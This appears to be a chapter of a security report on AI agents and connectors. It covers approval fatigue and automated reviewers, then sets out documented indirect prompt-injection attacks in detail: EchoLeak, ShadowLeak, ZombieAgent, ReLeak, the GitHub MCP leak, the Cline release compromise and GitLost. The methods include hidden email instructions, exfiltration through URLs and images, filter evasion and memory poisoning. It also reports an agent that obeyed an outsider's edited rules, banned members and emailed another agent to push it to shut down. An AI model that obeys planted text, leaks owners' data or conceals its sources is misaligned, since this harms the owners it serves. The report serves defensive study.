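Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Hyrax reports that in an Anthropic test that included dangerous commands, people stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

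Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention after enough clicking. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, though they may also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted.

Approval prompts can also lead people to remove the protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with `python`, which permits almost anything. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

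OpenAI had a second model review Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three ended with a question to the user. The sandbox therefore prevented far more prompts than the reviewer did, which weakens the case for OpenClaw's choice to leave both off.

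In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% when the tests also included deletion and tampering, partly because it classified some of those cases as too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

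Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that people have to stay involved because only they know what they want. In their survey of 21 production agents in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a run, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They took this as large-scale evidence for their view, but the industry soon moved toward automated review. OpenAI released its reviewer that same month, and in August Anthropic made automated review the default for most of its individual and team plans. They also object that an attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the reviewer as well, and this objection still applies.

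All these figures come from coding agents. Approval fatigue is probably a smaller problem for an assistant that sends a few emails a day, because it produces far fewer prompts and most owners can read an email more easily than a shell command. This assumes that the application requires approval for sending email but not for routine searches.

### Read-only and destructive labels

Chatbots and other AI applications need some way to tell which connector actions deserve a prompt. ChatGPT's approval cards and the confirmations in Google's Gmail server both depend on this distinction. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server label its own tools with annotations, and applications mostly use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol defines four hints that can be true or false:

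| Annotation | What it tells the application | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Assume that it can make changes |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Assume that it may |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | Assume that it isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Assume that it does |

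An application might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent runtime that treats a call as safe if the tool is labelled read-only or the call is a known harmless shell command such as `ls`. The defaults for unlabelled tools are cautious, but many servers don't label their tools, and an application that asked for approval each time would soon tire its users. Applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

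The server's developer writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files, and an application that trusts the label will skip the confirmation that might have prevented the deletion. The MCP specification therefore tells applications to treat these labels, which it calls annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use an application could make of a label it couldn't trust.

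The labels are most useful when the same organisation runs the server and the application, because then a wrong label is probably a mistake rather than an attack. Model Context Protocol notes that in practice most applications treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. If an owner needs to be certain that a tool can't change anything, they need a restriction that the tool's author doesn't control, such as a read-only credential or a sandbox.

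Even accurate labels can understate the risk. The assistant's mail search is read-only, so an application may run it without asking for approval, but it brings strangers' text and the owner's private mail into the model's context. The tool that opens GitHub issues only adds content, so its developer can accurately mark it as non-destructive, but it may make a private message public. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further annotations for trust and sensitivity, which an application could use to require approval for any outgoing message after the agent has read untrusted text.

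## How can an email or a web page turn an agent against its owner?

An instruction planted in an email can reach an agent even if its gateway accepts commands only from the owner and all its tools are labeled accurately. This kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, works only when three conditions hold: an outsider can write to something the agent reads, the agent has authority the outsider lacks, and the agent can take an action that carries data to the outsider or changes something the outsider couldn't change alone.

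The developer's assistant meets all three. Suppose a stranger sends the developer an email that looks like a bug report. One paragraph asks the reader to copy the contents of a configuration file from the private repository into a request to a diagnostics website, which belongs to the stranger. The developer doesn't open the email, but the next morning asks the assistant to summarize new bug reports.

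| What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| The mailbox accepts the stranger's email | Incoming mail is only something to read |
| The owner asks for a summary, and the mail search returns the email | If the owner started the task, the owner's instructions are the only ones in it |
| The model treats the planted paragraph as part of the task | The model can tell content from commands |
| The GitHub connector reads the file with the owner's token | A valid token means that the owner wants the file read |
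| The web-fetch tool requests an address that contains the file's text | Fetching a page only brings information in |
| The assistant posts an ordinary summary of bug reports | The owner would notice a theft |

Every program in this chain except the model works as its developers intended, so the theft is hard to spot in any one program's logs.

A web page can also carry the planted text. The email could look like a genuine bug report and link to an error log page that contains the instruction. A filter that scans incoming mail would not detect the instruction.

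### Sending data without a sending tool

The assistant in this example leaks data by requesting a web page, without sending an email or posting the file anywhere. A web address can carry data as well as name a page. If an address ends in `report?id=4821`, the number goes to the website's server, which usually records it. A model can put part of a private email in place of that number. Once the request arrives, the server has the data, even if it returns an error.

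Private data can also leak through images. Many chat applications display formatted answers and load any images the answers refer to. If the model writes an image address that contains private text, the owner's browser sends that text to the image's server as soon as the answer appears. The framework's rules about tool calls don't prevent this, because the model makes no tool call. An ordinary link can leak the text too, but only if the owner clicks it.

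Other programs also request web addresses automatically. A chat service may fetch a link to show a preview, and an office suite may process the links in a saved document. The request then comes from a well-known company's servers, possibly after the agent has stopped running.

Developers often respond by restricting an application to a list of approved sites. This fails if one of those sites will fetch any address it is given.

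### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a chatbot for organisations. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security used a single email to get data out. The email could come from any address, and the employee didn't have to click anything.

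Microsoft had several defences in place, and the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier was supposed to keep prompt injections away from the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email looked like ordinary office correspondence.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The same gap applied to images.
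- The employee's browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, nearly all of them Microsoft's. One was a Teams service that fetched whatever address it received, including the attacker's.
- Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer. The email told its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

The researchers also had to get Copilot to find the email. They made it long, divided it into sections on common subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. A question on any of these subjects could then bring the email into Copilot's context.

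The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files retrieved for the question. This was only part of what the employee could open, but the email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the email's sender as the party with less authority.

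Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft says EchoLeak affected no customers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first known prompt injection to be "weaponized" for data theft in a production AI system, which is too strong if "weaponized" means used against a real target. Willison (2025) describes the method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak stood out because it needed no particular action from the employee and put few limits on what an attacker could take.

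### ShadowLeak and the first repair

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail. In *ShadowLeak*, researchers at the security company Radware describe sending a test mailbox an email with instructions that a person might not see, for example in white text on a white background. The mailbox also held a genuine-looking personnel message with an employee's name and address. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee, it read both messages and opened a web address that contained the employee's details.

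The employee's browser made the first request in EchoLeak, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's own servers. A company monitoring its network and its employees' laptops would have seen nothing, and the user's screen showed no sign of the leak. Radware also found no restrictions on which sites the agent could contact comparable to the limits on images.

The model's safeguards blocked a planted instruction to send out personal data, both when it was stated plainly and when it was disguised as the user's own wish. At one point the agent searched for information about the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers succeeded after they presented failures as connection problems and told the agent to encode the personal details, supposedly for security, so that the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. That version worked every time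 in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't give the number of trials.

The security relied on a check of outgoing requests to recognise private data. This failed because the model prepares the data before the check runs, so a deceived model can disguise it.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As part of the fix, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them.

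In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, researchers got around this rule by supplying a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and having ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the private text. ChatGPT altered none of the addresses, so it leaked the text while following the rule.

OpenAI fixed this second flaw on 16 December 2025, just under three months after Radware's report. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent can now open links from emails only in limited cases. This is a better rule because it depends on where an address came from, which the attacker can't disguise by rewording the email. But it could also stop the agent from opening legitimate links to error logs that customers send to the developer in the running example.

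### ReLeak

The strongest case from 2026 involves the same product as EchoLeak and the same research team, which now belongs to Cato Networks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. In each, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieves it when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports three different ways out:

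| Way out | What carried the data | Microsoft's fix in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Bing, Microsoft's search service, fetched an image address that contained the data | 15 November |
| Saved file | Copilot created a document with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed it | 11 November |
| Code | Copilot ran a Python program that got past the sandbox's network restrictions | 17 September |

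Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cato had reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the slower repairs took around three months. Because the service is hosted, customers didn't have to install the fixes, but they also couldn't patch the flaws themselves while they waited.

The saved-file route is particularly hard for a person to catch. If Copilot had asked for approval, it would have asked to create a document, which is a routine task for an office assistant. The data left later, when a different program processed the file.

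Microsoft's defences against planted instructions failed to stop any of the three attacks. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had closed particular routes by which data could leave, but Copilot gained new abilities that could serve as other routes. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June, in which one click on a link could expose emails, sign-in codes and private files. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the link was a genuine microsoft.com one, and the data left through a request that Bing made. Bing had already served as such a route once that year.

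In these attacks, the outsider had to write every instruction in advance, without knowing what Copilot would find. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack without that limit. After a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, Lahav's team at the security company Rubrik could send further prompts into the session, read the answers and decide what to ask next. An attacker with this access can explore a mailbox much as its owner could.

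### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination behind these thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A system with all three is open to this kind of theft. The developer's assistant gets them from different connectors:

| Connector or feature | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching mail | Yes | Yes | No |
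| Sending mail | No | No | Yes |
| Reading the private repository | Yes | No | No |
| Reading public issues | No | Yes | No |
| Opening public issues | No | No | Yes |
| Discord support channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fetching web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying images from the web | No | No | Yes |

No single row has all three, so an owner who considers each connector separately may find every one acceptable. A web-fetch tool is fairly harmless in a chatbot that has no private data, and a mail search is much safer in an agent that can't contact the outside world. An agent with both tools has all three. An owner who refuses permission to send email but leaves web fetching on has blocked only the most obvious way for data to get out.

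Developers can miss this problem because they usually grant access to one service at a time. A developer might connect the mailbox one month and turn on web fetching another, and the mailbox's consent page describes only the mailbox. Using separate MCP servers doesn't solve the problem, because their results enter the same model context.

Outsiders can leave text in places other than email and web pages. Radware lists calendar invitations, shared documents, Teams messages and customer records among the sources ChatGPT could read. Many of the connectors to these sources also supply private data, so adding one can give an attacker both a place to put instructions and data to steal.

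The trifecta tests whether a theft is possible, not how likely it is, since a model may refuse the planted instruction, as ChatGPT did in Radware's early attempts. The test is also hard to act on, because almost any useful office assistant reads both outside mail and private files, and the ReLeak attacks show how hard it is to be sure that the agent has no way left to send data out.

It is also limited to data theft. An agent that can delete files, remove members from a Discord server or change a bank account number can do serious damage without sending private data to anyone.

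### An outsider writes the rules

Ash, an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, did that second kind of damage. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner suggested that they write a "constitution" together for the Discord server Ash managed. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was a GitHub Gist, a small shared text page, and the researcher could still edit it.

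The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. Some were harmless, such as one for speaking to certain users in pirate jargon. On another, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. A third let it send professional emails on request without permission.

To trigger a holiday, the researcher asked Ash whether it knew what day it was and told it to check the constitution. Ash complied and sent the agent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. Shapira and colleagues report only the attempt, not a shutdown.

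The researcher also added a table of banned members with invented reasons, such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed the people listed, including some of the other researchers. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash explained it and shared the link without being told to, so those agents could have come under the same rules.

Ash had accepted one version of the document and then followed the instructions in later versions. In tests by Lazer and colleagues, a redirected file link exploited a similar gap between a check and a later use.

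Saving a copy of the agreed text instead of a link would have closed this gap, because any later change would have needed a new decision. But it wouldn't have corrected the first mistake, which was letting someone other than the owner help write Ash's rules.

The same risk exists without a hostile co-author. If an owner's standing instructions tell an agent to follow a style guide on a shared wiki, anyone who can edit that page, now or in the future, can give the agent orders.

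Shapira and colleagues suggest that the holidays aroused less suspicion than explicit rules would have. That may be why the holidays worked when the encoded instructions in the same study failed, but the researchers didn't compare the two under the same conditions.

### What memory adds

A planted instruction normally stops affecting an agent without memory when the conversation ends, unless the agent reads the same email again. An agent with memory can save the instruction and load it into later conversations. Deleting the original email doesn't help, because the agent still has its saved copy.

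Ash and the other OpenClaw agents could edit both their memory files and the instruction files that OpenClaw loads on every turn. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important, and the agent may save a planted instruction in its notes. The instruction may then look like something the agent worked out or the owner said, because ordinary notes don't have to record whose text they came from.

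OpenAI had tried to keep memory and outside content apart in ChatGPT. Once a chat had used a connector, it couldn't use memory, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. In the ZombieAgent tests, Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

The researchers put their instructions in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved two rules. The first was to read and follow a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats.

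Like Ash's link to the constitution, the saved rule only pointed to text that someone else had written. It contained no stolen data and no suspicious address. Anyone inspecting the memory would also have had to find and read the email to understand what the rule did.

Radware also altered a user's medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. In a separate test, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which could then send the same malicious email to each address. The attack could spread this way even if ChatGPT had no permission to send mail.

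Memory remained a weak point in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks that different research teams published within ten days in July. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August Varonis disclosed Copilot flaws that combined malicious links with poisoned memory. Microsoft has patched them.

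### Demonstrations and real losses

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, and none has a known victim outside a test. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Cato knows of nobody who used the ReLeak flaws. Radware's two reports describe tests and don't identify any victims.

Most of those who found these flaws sell security products, so they benefit if their findings sound alarming. Ravia's article, for example, recommends Aim's own protection against scope violations. But Microsoft and OpenAI had no such reason to exaggerate, and they considered the flaws real enough to fix.

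The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an EchoLeak email could be written so that Copilot didn't list it as a source, and a ShadowLeak request left no trace on the user's computer. The providers can best look for past attacks because they hold the server logs. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than a security company's report that it knows of no cases, although Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked.

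Attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance's own investigation is the main source for how they did it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the steps that came before the theft.

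According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months before they used the internal AI tool to reach the systems that controlled Binance's wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals then continued for nearly four hours.

These findings establish that attackers used a company's AI tool in a very large theft, but not that an email or web page deceived the tool. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to give the tool orders as that engineer, without a planted instruction. Binance responded to the stolen access by rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

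The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a cybersecurity expert's view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, and that the hack exposed failures in workplace AI security. On the evidence so far, the theft better illustrates the danger of giving an internal AI tool access to valuable systems than the danger of indirect prompt injection. A filter for planted instructions would do little against an attacker who is already logged in as someone the agent should obey.

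## How can a public GitHub issue expose private code and secrets?

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue in a public repository, comment on one, or send a pull request (a proposed code change with a description and discussion). Maintainers often want an agent to read this text because sorting bug reports and reviewing outside contributions take up much of their time.

An agent that reads public issues can often read private repositories too, because its token covers the owner's whole account. Anything it writes in a public repository is immediately public. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that a single GitHub connector can therefore supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

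### A pull request that revealed a salary

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's own MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones containing personal projects. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to the account. They also planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, which any stranger could have opened.

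The user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, only to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the issues until it reached the planted one. It then read the user's private repositories and opened a pull request in the public repository. The pull request named a private project and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

| Request to GitHub | Why GitHub allowed it |
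|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | Anyone may read them |
| Read files in the private repositories | The token acts for their owner |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | The owner may propose changes there |

GitHub checked each of the agent's three requests separately and was right to allow each one, since an owner might ordinarily want any of them. The leak resulted from the sequence of requests. A stranger's text led the agent to private files, and the agent then copied their contents to a public page.

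*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an article on the German technology site heise online, agrees that the attack used no bug in the server. It explains that the agent could reach private data because the server works through the user's account. GitHub has since added server settings that would break this attack, although they make the agent less useful to its owner. Invariant Labs therefore overstated the problem when it argued that GitHub couldn't solve it by changing the server.

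A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have made the second request fail. Invariant Labs considers such fixed limits too rigid and proposes letting an agent use only one repository per session, with software between the agent and the server enforcing the rule. Under this rule, the agent couldn't have opened the private files after reading the public issue. It also couldn't have checked a public bug report against a private library, which a maintainer might reasonably want. The rule covers only the tools on its list, so someone has to add each new GitHub tool. Invariant Labs sells security software and recommends its own product for enforcing the rule, but any program that can inspect tool calls could enforce it.

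The user also had a chance to stop the attack. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, and a request to read a private repository would look odd to someone who had asked about public issues, which makes it a clearer warning than most approval prompts. Users who have chosen "always allow" don't see this prompt, and Invariant Labs reports that many choose that setting.

### When a stranger's issue starts the agent

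The planted issue in that demonstration had no effect until the user asked about the repository. In an automated workflow, an outsider doesn't have to wait for the user. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs on temporary machines, called runners, on a schedule or when something happens in a repository. Projects use these jobs to test code and publish releases, so some jobs hold passwords and tokens, which GitHub calls secrets. Maintainers can add an agent to a job, for example to answer each new issue.

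*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in such workflows, reports that the job gives the agent a token for the repository and lets it post public comments and run shell commands on the runner. In some configurations the agent can also start further workflows. The study covers cases in which an outside contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval, so the outsider controls both when the agent runs and what it reads. OpenClaw's pairing codes are meant to keep strangers from starting an agent, but a workflow that answers strangers' issues can't use such a check.

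A GitHub Actions job can also access more than its GitHub permissions suggest. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a job shares one trust domain by default, and secrets are stored in environment variables and files that every process on the machine can read. An agent with shell access may follow instructions in an issue to search for those secrets.

### How an issue title led to a compromised release

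The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT had no known victims outside tests, but the attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached real users in February 2026.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* says that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and that the model could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, showed how an outsider could get from there to Cline's releases:

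1. The outsider puts an instruction in an issue's title, which the workflow copies straight into the model's prompt. The model follows it and runs the outsider's code on the runner.
2. That code replaces files in a cache, a store of downloaded software that the project's workflows share to save time.
3. The nightly release workflow loads the altered files, and the outsider's code runs again, now in a job that holds the publishing tokens.
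4. The outsider copies the tokens and can publish software under Cline's name.

The maintainers had restricted the first job. Its GitHub token could write to issues but only read the code, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's API. Those permissions didn't govern the cache, which any workflow on the main branch could write to, even one that never used caching. A reviewer who looked only at the permissions could therefore have wrongly judged the job fairly safe. The tokens for nightly releases were also as powerful as those for normal releases, because the software registries tied each token to a publisher or package rather than a type of release.

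Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after Khan published the findings on 9 February, removing the workflow within 30 minutes. The maintainers also tried to replace their publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry developers use to install JavaScript software. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen Cline tokens still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

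On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, describes an added script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

The thief very likely got in through an issue. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release jobs from 31 January to 3 February but couldn't confirm where it had started. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm grith.ai, which identified an issue with an instruction embedded in its title from 28 January, three days before the first signs of tampering. Cline also traces the exposed token to the triage workflow.

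#### The number and severity of the installations

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by StepSecurity, a company that monitors software releases, gives the best available figure, about 4,000 downloads. Krebs on Security writes of "thousands of systems", but there may be fewer affected machines than downloads, because automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and one machine may do so repeatedly. Cline gives no count, so it is unknown how many people ended up with OpenClaw, and the number may be well below 4,000.

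Accounts also differ on how bad the result was. Likhith overstates it by calling OpenClaw a persistent foothold for an attacker because its gateway runs in the background with broad access to the machine. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the installation didn't start the gateway, and he considered the overall impact low. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found the program itself identical.

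The thief could have done much more with the same token, because an altered version of Cline would have run with the permissions of each developer who installed it, including access to their code and keys. Khan's attack chain also led to the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which had over five million installs, but Cline had correctly replaced those tokens on 9 February.

Cline now describes its old setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the agent from issue triage and says any future version will be read-only, with no shell. Publishing jobs no longer use the shared cache. Releases on npm must now come from Cline's own workflow, which proves its identity each time, so there is no long-lived token to steal. According to Likhith, earlier releases already carried this proof, but npm still accepted the old token as an alternative. The bad release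 lacked the proof, and StepSecurity noticed this 14 minutes after the release appeared.

### Beyond GitHub issues

Researchers found similar weaknesses in other developer tools during 2026. Hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and managing code, could lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions, according to Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. Tenet Security planted instructions in fake error reports on Sentry, a monitoring service that accepts reports from anyone with a project's public key. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack had an 85% success rate across popular coding agents and that at least 2,388 organisations were exposed. In a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code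 users to remote control of their machines, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

### What owners can switch off in GitHub's server

GitHub offers several restrictions, and each interrupts the attack at a different point.

| Restriction | Step it breaks | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown mode | Reading the stranger's issue | Help with outsiders' reports |
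| Fewer tools | Any step that needs a missing tool | Tasks the owner didn't foresee |
| Read-only mode | Publishing through the GitHub connector | All changes, including new issues |
| Secret scanning | Publishing a recognisable key | Little |
| Separate write job | Unchecked writes by the agent | Writes in the middle of a task |

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode for its MCP server that filters text by author. In public repositories, the agent gets content only from people with push access (permission to change the code). If it requests a stranger's issue, the server returns an error, and some other tools omit strangers' content from their results. This would have stopped the Invariant Labs attack at the first step. The owner has to turn the mode on, and it doesn't affect private repositories, as Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown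 Mode* notes.

Lockdown mode suits an agent that works through tasks written by the maintainers, but it works poorly for a support agent. GitHub gives issue triage as an example of a workflow that the mode protects, but a triage agent that can read only the maintainers' issues would miss most of the issues it is meant to sort.

Filtering by author can also let a stranger's words through under a trusted name. In the running example, the assistant copies a customer's bug report from an email into a new GitHub issue. The issue's author is the owner's account, which has push access, so lockdown mode will show the text, including any instruction planted in the email, to any agent that reads the issue later.

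The filter has also had a bug. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* reports that when several people shared one web-based copy of the server, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

In read-only mode, the server leaves out every tool that makes changes, even if the owner has selected a group that contains one. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents it as an option for people who don't want to grant write permissions. An agent in this mode can still explain code or summarise issues. It couldn't have opened the pull request in the Invariant Labs demonstration, but the developer's assistant could still leak a private file through its web-fetch tool.

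Owners can restrict the agent less drastically by choosing which tools it gets. According to GitHub's description, the server groups tools by subject, such as issues or pull requests, and loads a default selection if the owner doesn't choose. Since December 2025, owners have also been able to select individual tools. An agent that only needs to answer questions could have one tool for reading files and another for reading issues. However, choosing tools limits what the agent can do, not which repositories it can reach. A tool that reads public files can also read private ones if the token allows it, and removing the pull request tools does little to prevent leaks if the agent can still post comments.

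Secret scanning requires the least work from the owner. GitHub (2025) introduced it for tool calls that involve public repositories, to catch keys and tokens before an agent publishes them. Scanning can detect these secrets because they often have a recognisable format. It wouldn't have helped the user in the Invariant Labs demonstration, because the leaked salary and plan to move abroad had no such format.

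As with the controls in Proton Mail connectors, an agent that can read the token from a file can bypass all of these settings, but not the token's own limits.

### Giving the writing to a separate job

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, its feature for running agents in Actions, on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. GitHub says the agent runs in a container behind a firewall that limits which sites it can reach. Other containers hold the GitHub token and the model provider's key, and pass on the agent's requests without exposing either credential to it. Cline's triage agent had none of this separation and ran commands directly on the runner.

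The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it. Instead, it submits a structured request, such as a proposed comment, which the system holds until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks whether the workflow's author allowed that kind of write and whether the agent has exceeded a limit, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes secrets and can strip web addresses. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that separate jobs with the necessary permissions then carry out the requests that pass.

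This gives the owner less flexibility. The agent can't create an issue and then use its number in the next step, because the issue doesn't exist until the run is over. SSW, a software consultancy, advises splitting such tasks into several workflows. Workflows triggered by pull requests also ignore forks by default. Forks are copies of a repository, and outsiders usually prepare their changes in them, so their pull requests get no automatic review unless the owner changes the default. According to GitHub's security guidance, owners can allow chosen forks or all of them.

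#### A permitted comment with private text in it

Checking writes doesn't help much if the owner allowed the harmful write. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* disclosed how researchers at Noma Security had obtained private text from an Agentic Workflow. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment in reply, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

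The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and asked for, among other things, the contents of a README file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers found that one ordinary linking word made the model continue instead of refusing.

There was no obvious reason for a separate write job to reject the comment. Its checks allowed comments, and a README can be entirely plain text, with no key or web address for a filter to remove. The checks could not detect that the text had come from a private repository.

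The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix, and that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added the warning by the time of the report. But Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which suggests a fix that doesn't depend on the model. If the workflow's credential had covered only the public repository, the agent couldn't have read the private file, however the issue was worded.

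The risk of read access is easy to overlook when a system carefully controls write access. A software executive quoted by InfoQ advises treating everything in an agent's private repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public". This advice suits an agent that reads strangers' issues and replies in public, but not one that does neither.

GitHub said in March 2026 that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of the person who wrote the text. A control based on whether the repository is public could block an agent from posting a public comment after it had read private code, without having to detect that code in the comment.

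Until the developer in the running example can rely on such a rule, the safest triage workflow uses a token that gives access only to the public repository. It could label reports, ask for missing details and compare a bug with the public code. If the cause might be in the unreleased code, the developer would have to check that code personally or start a separate agent that can't post publicly.

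## What if the connector itself is malicious or badly written?

In the attacks described so far, the harmful text came from an email, a web page or an issue, and the connectors carried out the model's tool calls. But a connector is a program that someone else wrote. An owner who installs one trusts its code, its tool descriptions, the results it returns and its future updates.

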